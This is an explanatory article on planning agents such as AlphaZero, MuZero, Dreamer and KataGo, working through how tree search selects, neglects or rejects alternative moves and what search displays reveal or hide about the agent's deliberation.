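# Showing the alternatives a planning agent rejected: search trees, value estimates and what they reveal of its deliberation

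## What does a planning agent compute before it acts, and what of it can be shown?

A planning agent is a program that uses a model of its surroundings to predict what several possible actions would lead to, then chooses among them based on those predictions. The best-known examples play chess and Go; others play video games or control simulated robots. The designers of such a program can record which actions it tried in the model, how good each one seemed, and how much computation each one received. People have displayed these records in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the agent's deliberation. Deliberation here means the computation that leads from a situation to an action, including the work on actions that the agent did not take.

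### One chess position

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) includes a picture of AlphaZero's search in one position from a match against Stockfish, a conventional champion chess program. Black had just moved the queen to f8, and AlphaZero, playing White, could reply by pushing a pawn to c6 or d5, among other moves. It played d5, so c6 is a *rejected alternative*, an action the agent could have taken but did not.

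The position is the *state*, the description of the situation in which the agent must choose. It includes castling rights and any repeated positions as well as the placement of the pieces, since these also affect what can happen next. Each legal move is an *action*. A *policy* assigns a probability to every available action. AlphaZero's policy comes from a neural network that takes the position as input. The *prior* of c6 is the probability the network gives that move before any looking ahead.

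A *value* is a number for how good a state or an action is. AlphaZero's network estimates the average result from a position, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If White wins half the games from a position and draws the other half, the position's value for White is 0.5. The program only ever has a *value estimate*, not the true value. This term can mean either the network's output for a single position or the average of such outputs over all the positions that the search reached through a given move.

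To look ahead, the program has to predict the board after d5. It does this with a *world model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often a reward such as points scored. The rules of chess are a perfect world model, but an agent playing a video game isn't given such rules, so a network has to learn them from experience. Applying the world model several times in a row (d5, then a black reply, then White's next move) gives a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states under a sequence of actions. Many rollouts from one position share their first moves, and storing them together gives a *search tree*, with the present position at the root, a branch for each move the program examined, and statistics on every branch.

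No program can build the whole search tree for chess or Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes roughly 35 to the 80th power lines of play, a number with more than 120 digits. Go has far more, with about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. Any search therefore leaves out almost all of the tree, and a person who wants to understand the program's choice has to know something about what it left out.

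### Three ways of choosing

AlphaZero searches a tree of moves using the true rules of the game. The search consists of *simulations*, each of which starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every step, the program picks a move using a formula that favours a high average value, a high prior and few earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it. The program then includes the new value in the average for every branch along the path and raises each branch's *visit count* by one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches, the program plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the move with the highest value. Its search is selective by the standards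 of computer chess, covering about 60,000 positions a second, compared with some 60 million for Stockfish.

MuZero, also from DeepMind, searches a tree too, but with a learned model in place of the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns what the agent observes, such as a board or the last few screens of a game, into a *latent state*, a vector of numbers with no built-in human meaning. The second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The third takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. The search then works much as it does in AlphaZero, and MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero does. But training doesn't require a latent state to contain enough information to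 reconstruct the board. The program checks which moves are legal only at the root, so deeper branches could in principle contain illegal moves, and the search can continue past the end of the game. De Vries and Voskuil, who built visualizations of MuZero, use tic-tac-toe to show that it tries moves inside a neural network, whereas AlphaZero tries them in an actual game. Someone inspecting a MuZero tree can therefore read the visit counts and values on its branches, but will find a list of numbers where AlphaZero's tree has a position. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) adds a *decoder*, a network that turns the vector back into a picture or a board, with results that vary from game to game.

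Dreamer works differently because it predicts the outcomes of actions during training, not when it acts, so whether it counts as a planning agent depends on which stage is considered. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a world model, a "critic" that estimates values and an "actor" that is the policy. During training, the world model generates rollouts of up to 16 steps, starting from situations in the agent's stored experience. The researchers call these rollouts imagined because no action in them takes place in the real environment. When an action leads to a better return than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it in such a state. When the agent acts, it has only a set of action probabilities from the policy. It samples an action from them "without lookahead planning", so it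 builds no search tree and predicts no outcomes for the actions it passes over.

Dreamer 4, the latest version in these sources, uses the same principle with a larger model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone, without any practice in the game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 starts only one imagined rollout from each stored situation, whereas earlier versions started several, so even training does not normally produce alternative futures that branch from the same moment.

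### Two kinds of display

Silver and colleagues' figure of the chess position is a good example of how to display a search tree. Each position is a circle containing its value estimate from White's side, rescaled so that 0 is a certain loss and 100 a certain win. The thickness of the circle's border shows the position's share of the visits. The figure repeats the tree five times, after a hundred simulations, a thousand, and so on up to a million, so a viewer can follow how the search divided its effort between c6 and d5 as it went on. A single final tree would not show this.

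Each of the five trees shows only the ten positions the search visited most. After a hundred simulations, these may be a fair share of what the search examined. After a million, which would take AlphaZero about 17 seconds at one position per simulation, they are a very small share.

Other layouts dispense with the branching diagram. For AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, Silver, Huang and colleagues explained one move from an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui with six views of the same decision:

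- the value network's estimate for the position after each possible move;
- the average value of each move over the search, from the value network alone;
- the same average from fast rollouts played to the end of the game;
- the prior of each move, where it exceeds 0.1%;
- the percentage of simulations that went through each move;
- the *principal variation*, the line of play that the search rates best for both sides, as a numbered sequence of stones.

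An orange circle marks the move with the highest number for each statistic, so the viewer can see when the network's first guess differs from the result of the search. A person can also agree or disagree with the moves in the principal variation. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the predicted move.

A *rendered future* is a single rollout decoded into images or video, usually for the action the agent took, and it has none of this apparatus. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues gave Dreamer's world model five real images and a complete list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames from these alone. The predicted frames show a walk through a maze in one case and a four-legged robot in the other. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also decoded some of Dreamer 4's training rollouts, and the frames show the player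 breaking blocks, using tools and working at a crafting table.

People can follow such pictures without knowing anything about search or its notation. The pictures also reveal mistakes that a table of numbers would hide. If an object vanishes halfway through the film, the world model no longer represents it. But the actions in the maze and robot films were supplied as inputs, and the frames include no value estimates, visit counts or alternative sequence of actions to compare with the one shown. The frames are also translations of latent states into images for people to view, whereas Dreamer's actor and critic learn from the latent states directly.

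### Why the rejected alternatives matter

A chess player who asks why AlphaZero pushed the pawn to d5 probably has some other move in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a review of social science research on how people explain things, holds that a request for an explanation has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q out. It calls Q the *foil*. In one of its examples, Elizabeth opens a door, and someone could ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael opened it. These questions about the same event need different answers.

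*Explainable AI (2017)*, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases and can skip the causes they share. A full account of why AlphaZero played d5 would have to include the millions of training games that shaped its network, but explaining why it played d5 rather than c6 can start from the two branches and their numbers.

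*Explaining Explanations in AI (2018)* reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrast if it were. The case for showing rejected alternatives still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that a reason for a choice is *usually* a reason for choosing it over something else. If so, a film of the future after d5 leaves out half of what the chess player asked about. It may show that d5 leads to a good position, but c6 might lead to one that is just as good or better.

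The person asking for an explanation picks the foil, the alternative to compare with the agent's choice, but the search tree has a value for it only if the program simulated it. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that learned to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man well with six simulations per move, although the game offers eight actions. At least two actions in every such search are therefore *unexpanded*: they have a prior, but no simulation passed through them, so the search has no value for them. A player who asks why the agent did not go left may be asking about one of these actions, and then the tree contains no comparison to report.

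### How much of the deliberation?

A display of a search tree can leave out parts of the deliberation in several ways. It may omit branches that are in the record, as the ten-circle pictures do. The record itself keeps only a few statistics for each branch, and an average value of 60 out of 100 does not show a viewer what was wrong with the move. Part of the choice also takes place inside the networks, where there are no branches to draw, and the size of that part varies. When Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed a fully trained MuZero only a single simulation in Atari games, so that the policy network in effect chose the move alone, it still performed well. They attribute this to the policy having absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. In Go, longer searches helped much more. A complete and accurate tree could therefore explain much of a decision in Go but rather little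 of one in an Atari game, where the policy network's prior may have determined the move before the search began.

A rendered future shows what the model predicts will happen, which a tree of vectors does not, but it omits the comparison between alternatives. How much of the deliberation each display recovers therefore depends on the agent as well as on what is drawn. AlphaZero's tree already contains real board positions, so a rendered future adds little. MuZero's tree contains the comparison, but its vectors must be decoded before anyone can see what was being compared. Dreamer builds no tree when it acts, and a rendered future shows its world model's predictions, which the policy did not use to choose the action.

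## Why does a tree search drop an alternative?

AlphaZero runs simulations one after another, each following a single branch. A move falls behind because the simulations follow other branches, not because any step discards it. Explaining why White didn't push the pawn to c6 therefore means explaining how the program chose a branch, many thousands of times, and what each choice changed.

### One simulation

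The tree has a branch for every action available in a state, and each branch stores a few numbers. In MuZero, according to Schrittwieser and colleagues, these are the visit count, average value, prior, predicted reward and next state. A simulation reads these numbers on the way down the tree and updates some of them on the way back up.

Each simulation begins with selection, in which the program follows the highest-scoring action from one state to the next. Selection requires no new predictions because earlier simulations have already stored the states along the way. It ends when the program picks an action that no simulation has taken before.

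Expansion then adds the state that this action leads to. Each action available in the new state gets a branch with a visit count of 0 and a prior from the policy network. A simulation adds at most one node, so a search of 800 simulations examines at most 800 states beyond the root. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains in its appendix on AlphaGo that the program expanded a position only after its visit count had passed a threshold, so it could reach the same position several times without listing any moves from it.

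Evaluation gives the network's value estimate for the new state, v, and backup uses it to update the average of every branch on the path:

new Q = (n · Q + v) / (n + 1)

Here Q and n are the branch's average and visit count before the update. If four earlier simulations through a branch averaged 0.50 and the new evaluation is 0.70, the average rises to 0.54. After 80 earlier simulations with the same average, it would rise only to 0.502. The value of a well-visited move also falls slowly. If the search finds a strong opponent reply late, the value drops only as more simulations follow that reply, and anyone who looks at the tree in the meantime will overrate the move.

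How the program passes v up the tree depends on the game. In chess, what is good for White is bad for Black, so the program flips the sign of v at each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In a video game, the agent may collect points before it reaches the new state. If two actions lead to that state, MuZero credits the earlier one with r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·v, where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards and γ is a discount (0.997 in Atari games) that makes later rewards count slightly less.

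### The selection rule

The score that decides where a simulation goes is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and the program takes the action for which it is largest. Q is again the action's average value and n its visit count, and P is its prior. N is the total number of visits to all the actions in that state, and c is a constant that the designers set.

The second part of the score is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely visited. It grows when the program simulates another action, because N rises, and shrinks when the program visits the action itself, because 1 + n rises faster than √N. An action with a prior above zero can't stay unvisited forever, since its bonus would grow without limit. But √N grows slowly, and most searches end long before the bonus for a low-prior action is large enough for the program to try it.

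A larger c gives the prior more weight relative to the value. Schrittwieser and colleagues use 1.25 plus a term that grows very slowly with N, bringing the total to about 1.29 after 800 visits. Czech, Korus and Kersting, in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, use about 2.5 in their chess engine because its values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Someone comparing scores from two programs has to know the scale of each.

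Points in a video game have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales its averages before it applies the rule. It subtracts the lowest value in the current tree and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. A rescaled value of 0.9 means that the action's average is close to the highest value found so far in this search. A simulation that finds a new highest value elsewhere in the tree can change this number without adding any information about the action itself.

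The rule also needs a value for actions that have no visits and so no average, and programs fill in a placeholder. MuZero uses 0. Czech and colleagues count an unvisited move as a loss, which is −1 on their scale and equivalent to MuZero's 0. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that starts unvisited moves slightly below the value of the position they belong to, and Leela has a separate setting for the placeholder, called "first-play urgency". None of these numbers is evidence about the move. If a display prints them in the same column as the real averages, as an engine read-out might, viewers may mistake them for results of the search.

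### Four moves and 100 simulations

To see what the rule does, suppose a position offers four moves, A, B, C and D, and each move returns the same value every time it is simulated. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) also analyses AlphaZero in this simplified setting. Values run from 0 to 1, c is 1, and unvisited moves have a placeholder value of 0.

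At the start N is 0 and all four scores are 0, so let the highest prior break the tie. The first simulation goes to A. A's score is then 0.50 + 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.80, while B has only its bonus of 0.30, and A gets the next simulation as well. A receives the first six. By then √N is 2.45, A's score has dropped to 0.71 and B's has risen to 0.73, so the seventh simulation opens B. C has to wait until the 47th. After 100 simulations the record looks like this:

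| Move | Prior P | Value Q on each visit | Visits n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 81 | 0.573 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 17 | 0.567 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 (not observed) | 0 | 0.100 |

The program plays A, the most visited move. D is much better, but the program can't detect this because its search has never visited D. While D is unvisited, its score is 0.01 × √N. To get a visit, D must exceed the leading score, which falls towards A's value of 0.50 as the search continues. That requires √N to be a little over 51. If the run continues, D gets its first visit after 2,626 simulations. A search limited to 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used per move in training, would never visit D.

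Once the search opens D, D's score jumps to about 1.16 and every later simulation goes to D. But A already has 2,476 visits by then, so a program that plays the most visited move would keep choosing A until about 5,100 simulations had run, even though D's recorded value had been 0.90 for half of that time.

The figure of 2,626 depends heavily on the placeholder value given to unvisited moves. If that value were 0.40, somewhat below the average value in this tree, D would get its first visit after about 220 simulations, even with the same prior and true values. A move may therefore have no visits partly because of a programming convention unrelated to the position.

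### How much of a lead comes from the prior?

A has about 4.8 times as many visits as B. Part of that lead comes from the network's prior, which was twice as high for A as for B, and the rest comes from A's higher value. A reader can use the selection rule to separate the two effects.

Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the move with the highest score soon drops back to the level of the others. The scores of the moves that the search keeps visiting therefore stay close to a common score, λ. Setting Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n) equal to λ and solving for the visit count gives

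n + 1 ≈ c · P · √N / (λ − Q)

In the example, λ is about 0.573 and √N is 10. The formula gives 82 for A, 17 for B and 2.4 for C, and the actual values of n + 1 are 82, 18 and 3. They differ mostly because a move can't receive a fraction of a visit. The formula doesn't apply to D, because its score is far from the common level.

Dividing A's formula by B's removes c and √N:

(n_A + 1) / (n_B + 1) ≈ (P_A / P_B) × (λ − Q_B) / (λ − Q_A)

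The first ratio on the right is 0.60/0.30, or 2, and the second is 0.173/0.073, or about 2.4. Their product is the lead of roughly 4.8 to 1. A difference of only 0.10 in value counts for more than a doubled prior because the second ratio compares each value's distance from λ, and A's value is much closer to it.

The split between prior and value changes as the search gets longer. After 2,626 simulations, λ has fallen to about 0.512. The prior still contributes a factor of 2, but the value now contributes a factor of about 9, and A leads B by 2,476 visits to 136. The network's first guess therefore explains a larger share of A's lead in the early tree than in the late one, so two people who each see only one of the trees can correctly reach different conclusions about how much that guess mattered.

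The calculation shows how the final counts arise, but it does not predict what would happen with other priors. If A and B each had a prior of 0.45, λ would settle slightly lower and A would lead by about 2.6 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, reached the same formula from another direction. Regularised policy optimisation is a family of methods that improve a policy by moving probability towards actions with high values, while charging a penalty for departing from the old policy. Grill and colleagues look for the probabilities y that maximise

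(average value under y) − w · KL(prior, y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the sum of P · log(P/y) over all actions. The weight w equals c · √N / (k + N), where k is the number of actions. The best probability for each action is w · P / (α − Q), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the balance formula above, divided by k + N, with α in place of λ. AlphaZero's designers worked out its rule by hand rather than deriving it from such an objective, but its visit shares come close to the solution.

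This describes more exactly how a search "starts from" the network's opinion. With four actions and c = 1, the weight on the prior falls from 0.096 after 100 simulations to 0.01 after 10,000. The penalty also becomes infinite if an action with a positive prior receives a probability of zero, so the exact solution never rules out such an action. It gives D, with its placeholder value of 0, a share of about 0.17%, which is a sixth of a visit in 100 simulations and is recorded as 0.

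Grill and colleagues use the comparison to argue that visit counts summarize a short search poorly. Counts are whole numbers, so five simulations can only express shares in steps of 20%. Counts also lag behind the values: immediately after D's first visit in the example, the exact solution would give D about 96% of the probability, but D has only one of the 2,627 visits. To test their argument, Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares in a smaller version of MuZero with the exact solution, both for choosing actions and for training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the modified program did much better than the original with five simulations per move, and the two performed similarly from about 24 simulations.

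The experiment measures game scores, not how well people understand a tree, and most of the improvement at five simulations came from better training targets. Still, it gives a viewer a good reason to look at the values as well as the visit counts when a program ran few simulations relative to the number of available actions.

### Moves that never made the list

People say that a search "pruned" a move in several different situations. In the most drastic, the move was never a candidate. A robot arm can turn each joint by any amount within its range, so a program can't make a branch for every action. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) deal with this in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* with Sampled MuZero, which randomly draws a small set of actions from a network's learned distribution and searches only those. According to *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous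 Control* (2026), this distribution is typically a Gaussian, or bell curve, for continuous actions, so most candidates lie close to the network's best guess. Other agents choose candidates by ranking actions, as a StarCraft agent does with a learned ranker.

If Sampled MuZero drew 20 times from the priors in the example, D would be missing from about 82% of searches. The trees from those searches would have no branch for D, not even one with zero visits. Only the list of candidates, if the program saved it, would show that D was absent, and the only correct explanation for why the agent didn't choose D would be that the draw didn't include it.

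A saved visit record may not show why the search skipped a move. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes an AlphaZero variant that restricts the search to some of the legal moves at the root. In its training data, every excluded move has a visit share of zero. A legal move that the search could have tried but never reached also has a share of zero, so the shares alone don't show which moves were excluded.

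A search that considers only the moves with the highest priors can do worse than no search at all. Danihelka and colleagues give an example in which three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1, and there is time for two simulations. A program that examines the two likeliest actions and plays the better one always gets 0, whereas drawing an action at random from the network's priors would average 0.2. A display of the two searched branches would not show that the program had excluded the best action.

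### Moves the search left unopened or barely touched

In the 100-simulation example, D was on the list, but the search never expanded it because the rule never selected it. Its branch records a prior of 0.01, zero visits and a placeholder value. An accurate explanation would be that the network gave D a 1% chance and that 100 simulations were too few for the bonus to make up for it. It would be false to say that the search found D to be worse than A.

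Whether the search opens a move can also depend on whether the program is training or being evaluated. In training games, AlphaZero and its descendants add random noise to the priors at the root so that they try a wider range of moves. *When Search Teaches Style* and many other systems turn this noise off for evaluation. If the noise raised D's prior from 0.01 to 0.05, with most of the increase taken from A's prior, D would get its first visit after about 130 simulations instead of 2,626. A tree from a training game may therefore contain a well-explored branch that the same network would never open in a match, so a viewer needs to know whether the tree came from training.

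C is different because the search visited it twice, so the record holds a real value for it, 0.20. The balance formula can therefore separate the effect of C's prior from the effect of its value. Compared with A, C was behind by a factor of 6.7 because of its prior and by a factor of about 5 because of its value, so an explanation that mentioned only the low value would omit the larger factor.

In this example, two visits are enough to know C's value exactly, but in a real search they would be network evaluations of two positions, and either could be badly wrong. The risk is greater with a learned world model. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions become less accurate the further ahead it looks, and that it can still play well because planning corrects many of the errors. If that correction comes from combining many evaluations, a branch with two visits will have had little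 correction.

A moderate number of visits doesn't mean that a move was rated highly either. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a move with an appreciable prior keeps getting simulations after another move already looks better, until its visit count has caught up with its prior. In the example, B received 17 visits mainly because the network had given it a prior of 0.30, although B's value was below A's every time. The visits therefore don't show that the program seriously considered B and found it a close second.

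### Moves that lose a round of sequential halving

Gumbel MuZero and Gumbel AlphaZero, built by Danihelka and colleagues, do have a step for rejecting actions, a tournament that replaces the selection rule at the root.

The program first draws a random number g for each action from the roughly bell-shaped Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior. The m actions with the highest sums become the candidates. This is equivalent to drawing m different actions at random according to their priors. In 19×19 Go, with 362 possible actions and 16 candidates, at least 346 actions receive no simulation at the root.

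*Sequential halving* then decides among the candidates. It divides the simulations equally between log₂(m) rounds, visits each remaining candidate equally often within a round, and drops the lower half at the end of it. The ranking uses the score

g + log P + (50 + n_max) · Q

where n_max is the visit count of the most visited action. The multiplier rises during the search, so the values count for more and the prior for less.

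With 16 simulations and all four moves from the earlier example as candidates, the program runs two rounds of eight. Here g is 0 for every move, as Danihelka and colleagues set it when they tested their Go programs. In the first round each move gets two simulations, and the multiplier is 52. The scores are 25.5 for A, 19.6 for B, 8.0 for C and 42.2 for D, so the program drops B and C. In the second round A and D get four simulations each, and the multiplier rises to 56. A scores 27.5 and D scores 45.8, so the program plays D.

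Sequential halving found move D in 16 simulations, while AlphaZero's rule didn't open it in 2,600. The comparison somewhat favors sequential halving because its candidate list had room for every move. If the list had held only two moves, D would have been on it in about 3% of searches.

The final visit counts are 6 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 6 for D. D clearly beat A on score, and B was much closer to surviving than C, but reading the counts like AlphaZero's would miss both differences. In such a tree, a move's visit count shows how many rounds it lasted, and its score at the end of its last round explains why it was eliminated. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares several of these programs, notes that the Gumbel versions use values instead of visit shares as training targets, because so few actions receive any visits.

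Even the score combines two reasons for dropping a move, a low prior and a low value. For Atari games, Danihelka and colleagues reduced the multiplier to a tenth and divided the values by their range within the tree. With those settings, the same four moves produce the same two finalists, but A beats D by 3.5 to 2.6. The search plays A even though it estimated D's value at 0.90 and A's at 0.50, because D's low prior outweighs its higher value. This can be sensible when value estimates are unreliable. A display would have to include the prior to explain the choice, and in a close contest it would also need the random numbers.

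The values recorded for unvisited actions can also mislead. When the program trains its network, it fills in each of these values with an estimate of what the policy would achieve on average, which would be about 0.45 in the example. Unlike a placeholder of 0, this estimate looks like an ordinary result, and only the visit count of 0 beside it shows that no simulation produced it.

Danihelka and colleagues prove that the tournament's choice is on average at least as good as acting from the policy network alone, if the values are correct. In 9×9 Go, their version learned to play with as few as two simulations per move, while ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. A tree that small can be drawn in full, whereas a tree from a million simulations has to be cut. However, the standard Gumbel MuZero runs the tournament only at the root. Below the root it keeps the ordinary selection rule,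 so the search can leave an opponent's best reply unopened for the same reason it left D unopened.

### Moves cut by a proof

Conventional chess programs such as Stockfish use *alpha–beta search*, which can skip parts of the tree that could not change the decision. Suppose such a program has worked out that move A guarantees White 0.50. It then turns to move B and finds a reply that holds White to 0.40. Black may have even better replies, but B can't be worth more than 0.40 to White because Black chooses the reply. The program therefore abandons B without examining Black's other replies.

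The record contains only an upper bound of 0.40 on B's value. The actual value may be much lower, so a display that prints "0.40" as B's value presents a bound as an exact value. The bound is still a better reason for rejecting B than anything in the 100-simulation tree, because it comes with a specific reply that a person can check on a board. It also doesn't depend on a prior, and a longer search to the same depth wouldn't overturn it.

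Alpha–beta search stops at some depth and estimates the value of the positions there, so the proof is only as reliable as those estimates. If the estimate after Black's reply is wrong, the bound is wrong too. Practical engines also skip or shorten many lines without any proof, because they look unpromising, so you can't tell from "Stockfish cut this move" whether the cut was based on a proof.

AlphaZero's averages give no such bounds, but a program can add proofs to them. The engine of Czech and colleagues detects when a line reaches the end of the game, or an endgame position whose result is already known, and works backwards from there. If it proves that a move loses by force, it sets the move's value to minus infinity and its prior to 0, so no later simulation tries that move. It also stores the number of moves until the game ends. A display could use this to give a complete reason, such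 as "this loses in six moves", based on the rules of chess rather than a network's estimate.

The same step destroys some evidence, because overwriting the prior with 0 erases how highly the network rated the move before the search. The network may have rated it highest, and someone looking for the network's mistakes would want to know that, so a program meant to be inspected should save the original prior separately. This method doesn't work in MuZero without changes, because MuZero's search doesn't stop at the end of a game, and even a line that ends in checkmate contributes a network estimate to the average.

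## What do existing tools display, and how are they read?

DeepMind's published figures set the pattern for later displays. AlphaGo's figures use a separate board for each statistic, and AlphaZero's redraw the tree as the search grows. AlphaGo's boards make it easy to find a move with a high prior and few simulations, but the only continuation they show is the principal variation, so a reader can't see the play AlphaGo predicted after a move it rejected. AlphaZero's trees do show replies to rejected moves such as c6, if those replies are among the ten most visited positions. But they omit priors, so a reader can't use them to work out how much of a lead came from the network's first guess, as in the example of moves A to D.

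The programs that people use to analyse games mostly print rows of numbers instead, one row per move.

### Leela's statistics for one move

In *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation* (jp, Zulli and cma6, 2019), a discussion on a computer chess forum, a Leela developer who posts as crem explained a sample row for the pawn move e2–e4. It contains these fields:

- N, 329 (+4): the visit count, plus four visits that other processor threads had not finished when the program printed the row;
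- P, 38.12%: the prior;
- V, −12.34%: the network's value for the position right after the move, without any search;
- Q, −0.2325: the average value over everything the search examined below the move;
- U, 0.2394: the bonus from the selection rule;
- Q+U, 0.0069: the score that decides where the next simulation goes.

V and Q use the same scale, although the program prints one as a percentage and the other as a decimal. V, the network's first estimate for e4, was about −0.12, and Q, the average after 329 visits, was about −0.23, so the positions further down the branch were worse than the first one suggested. A reader needs both numbers to see this, and it is the closest thing in the row to a reason for rejecting e4.

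The bonus can be used to estimate the total number of visits across all moves. For e4, with a prior of 38.12% and 329 visits, the selection rule gives about 207 for c · √N, where N is that total. With the default constants in the December 2019 option list for Lc0, the program's short name, N is roughly 3,800. If crem's numbers come from a real search, e4 had 38% of the prior but only about 9% of the visits.

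Leela prints such a row for every candidate move, so even a move that no simulation has tried is shown with a prior. The Q shown for that move is a placeholder that the selection rule needs. According to the option list, the default placeholder is the value of the current position minus 1.20, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. In an even position, an untried move can therefore look as bad as a forced loss.

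Two other defaults affect how to read the row. Leela evens out the network's probabilities before searching, so P is less extreme than the network's raw output. Its "smart pruning" also stops searching moves that can't catch up with the leading move before the search ends. A rejected move may therefore have few visits partly because time was running out, and visit counts no longer exactly reflect the selection rule's balance between prior and value.

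The row doesn't show the moves that follow e4, so a reader learns that e4 turned out worse than expected but not which reply was responsible. A separate setting lets Leela print up to 500 lines of play, but the default is one. The statistics are also off by default, so someone who doesn't change the settings sees the best line but no rejected alternatives.

### Ten visits on an empty board

KataGo, an open-source Go program that also follows AlphaZero's design, prints the continuation along with the statistics. Its *symmetry.txt.log* records a test in which it chose Black's first move with only ten visits, so we can go through the whole read-out. Letters stand for columns and numbers for rows.

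| Rank | Move | Visits | Prior | Win rate | Lower confidence bound | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q3 | 4 | 8.99% | 50.2% | 34.7% | R16, D3, D17 |
| 2 | R4 | 2 | 8.90% | 49.3% | −4.0% | R16 |
| 3 | Q17 | 2 | 8.73% | 49.3% | −4.0% | D3 |
| 4 | C4 | 1 | 8.60% | 51.8% | −73.2% | none |

Above these rows, a summary line for the empty board shows ten visits and a win rate of 49.7%. The four moves received nine of those visits, and the tenth was the network's evaluation of the empty board.

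KataGo ranks Q3 first. Q3's four visits produced a four-move line starting with Q3, so each visit added one move to the same line. The search tried only one white reply, R16. This principal variation is therefore the only continuation of Q3 that the search examined, although readers usually take a principal variation for the best play by both sides. KataGo can also report the number of visits to each move in the line, according to the documentation of *katago-analysis 0.1.2* on docs.rs. Here, those numbers would fall from 4 to 1.

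R4 and Q17 received two visits each, enough to explore one reply to each move. C4 has the highest win rate in the table, 51.8%, but KataGo ranks it last. It received only one visit, so it has no continuation and its win rate comes from a single network evaluation.

On an empty Go board, Q3, R4, Q17 and C4 must be equally good, because rotating or reflecting the board turns each into the others. All four place a stone on the third line from one edge and the fourth line from the next. The differences between their win rates in the table are therefore entirely error. They arise because the network gives slightly different outputs for a rotated or reflected board, and because the search went deeper in some branches than in others. A reader who sorted the table by win rate would wrongly conclude that C4 is 1.7 percentage points better than Q3.

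The table omits 358 of the 362 legal moves (361 points and a pass). The four priors add up to 35%, so nearly two thirds of the network's probability is on moves that don't appear. KataGo includes the priors of all moves only if the user asks for them.

The win rate in the summary line is lower than the one for Q3 because it averages over the whole search, including rejected moves. This confuses people who follow a game move by move. In *Some Qestions about KataGo and Lizzie*, a player who posts as thirdfogie noticed that White's win rate rose from 29.3% to 31.2% after White played the "correct" move, and doubted that having one fewer move left to play could explain such a large increase. Part of such a rise can occur because the average includes simulations of weaker alternatives before the move but not after it.

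### What a confidence bound corrects

A *lower confidence bound* is the value minus a margin for uncertainty. In textbook statistics, the margin is a multiple of s/√n, where s measures how much the results vary and n is the number of results. After a single visit there is no variation to measure, so a program has to assume a large margin.

In the table, KataGo's margin is 125 percentage points after one visit, 53 after two and 15 after four. Later in the same log, in a search on a small board, a move with 12 visits has a margin of 5 points. The bound is a way to rank moves, not a forecast of how badly C4 might turn out, since a win rate of −73% is impossible. The ranking here is sensible because C4's lead of 1.7 points is small compared with a margin of 125.

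KataGo rejected C4 because the search hardly examined it. A low bound doesn't mean that a move is bad. To show that C4 is worse than Q3, the search would need to bring C4's upper bound, its value plus the margin, below Q3's lower bound. KataGo doesn't print upper bounds, but a reader can calculate C4's by adding the margin to its value, and the result is far above 100%.

A much longer search of the same empty board shows the limit of the correction. In *KataGo stares at the empty board for a long time* (xela, lightvector and others, 2020), a forum member let an earlier version of KataGo run for 90 minutes and 3.2 million visits. The log gives values in "cents", from −100 for a certain loss to +100 for a certain win, with a small allowance for the score. Black's chosen move, Q16, has a value of −14.38 and a lower bound of −14.39, while Q4 has a value of −14.66 and a lower bound of −14.70.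 The two values differ by 0.28, far more than the 0.01 and 0.04 that separate them from their lower bounds, so by the bounds Q16 is clearly better.

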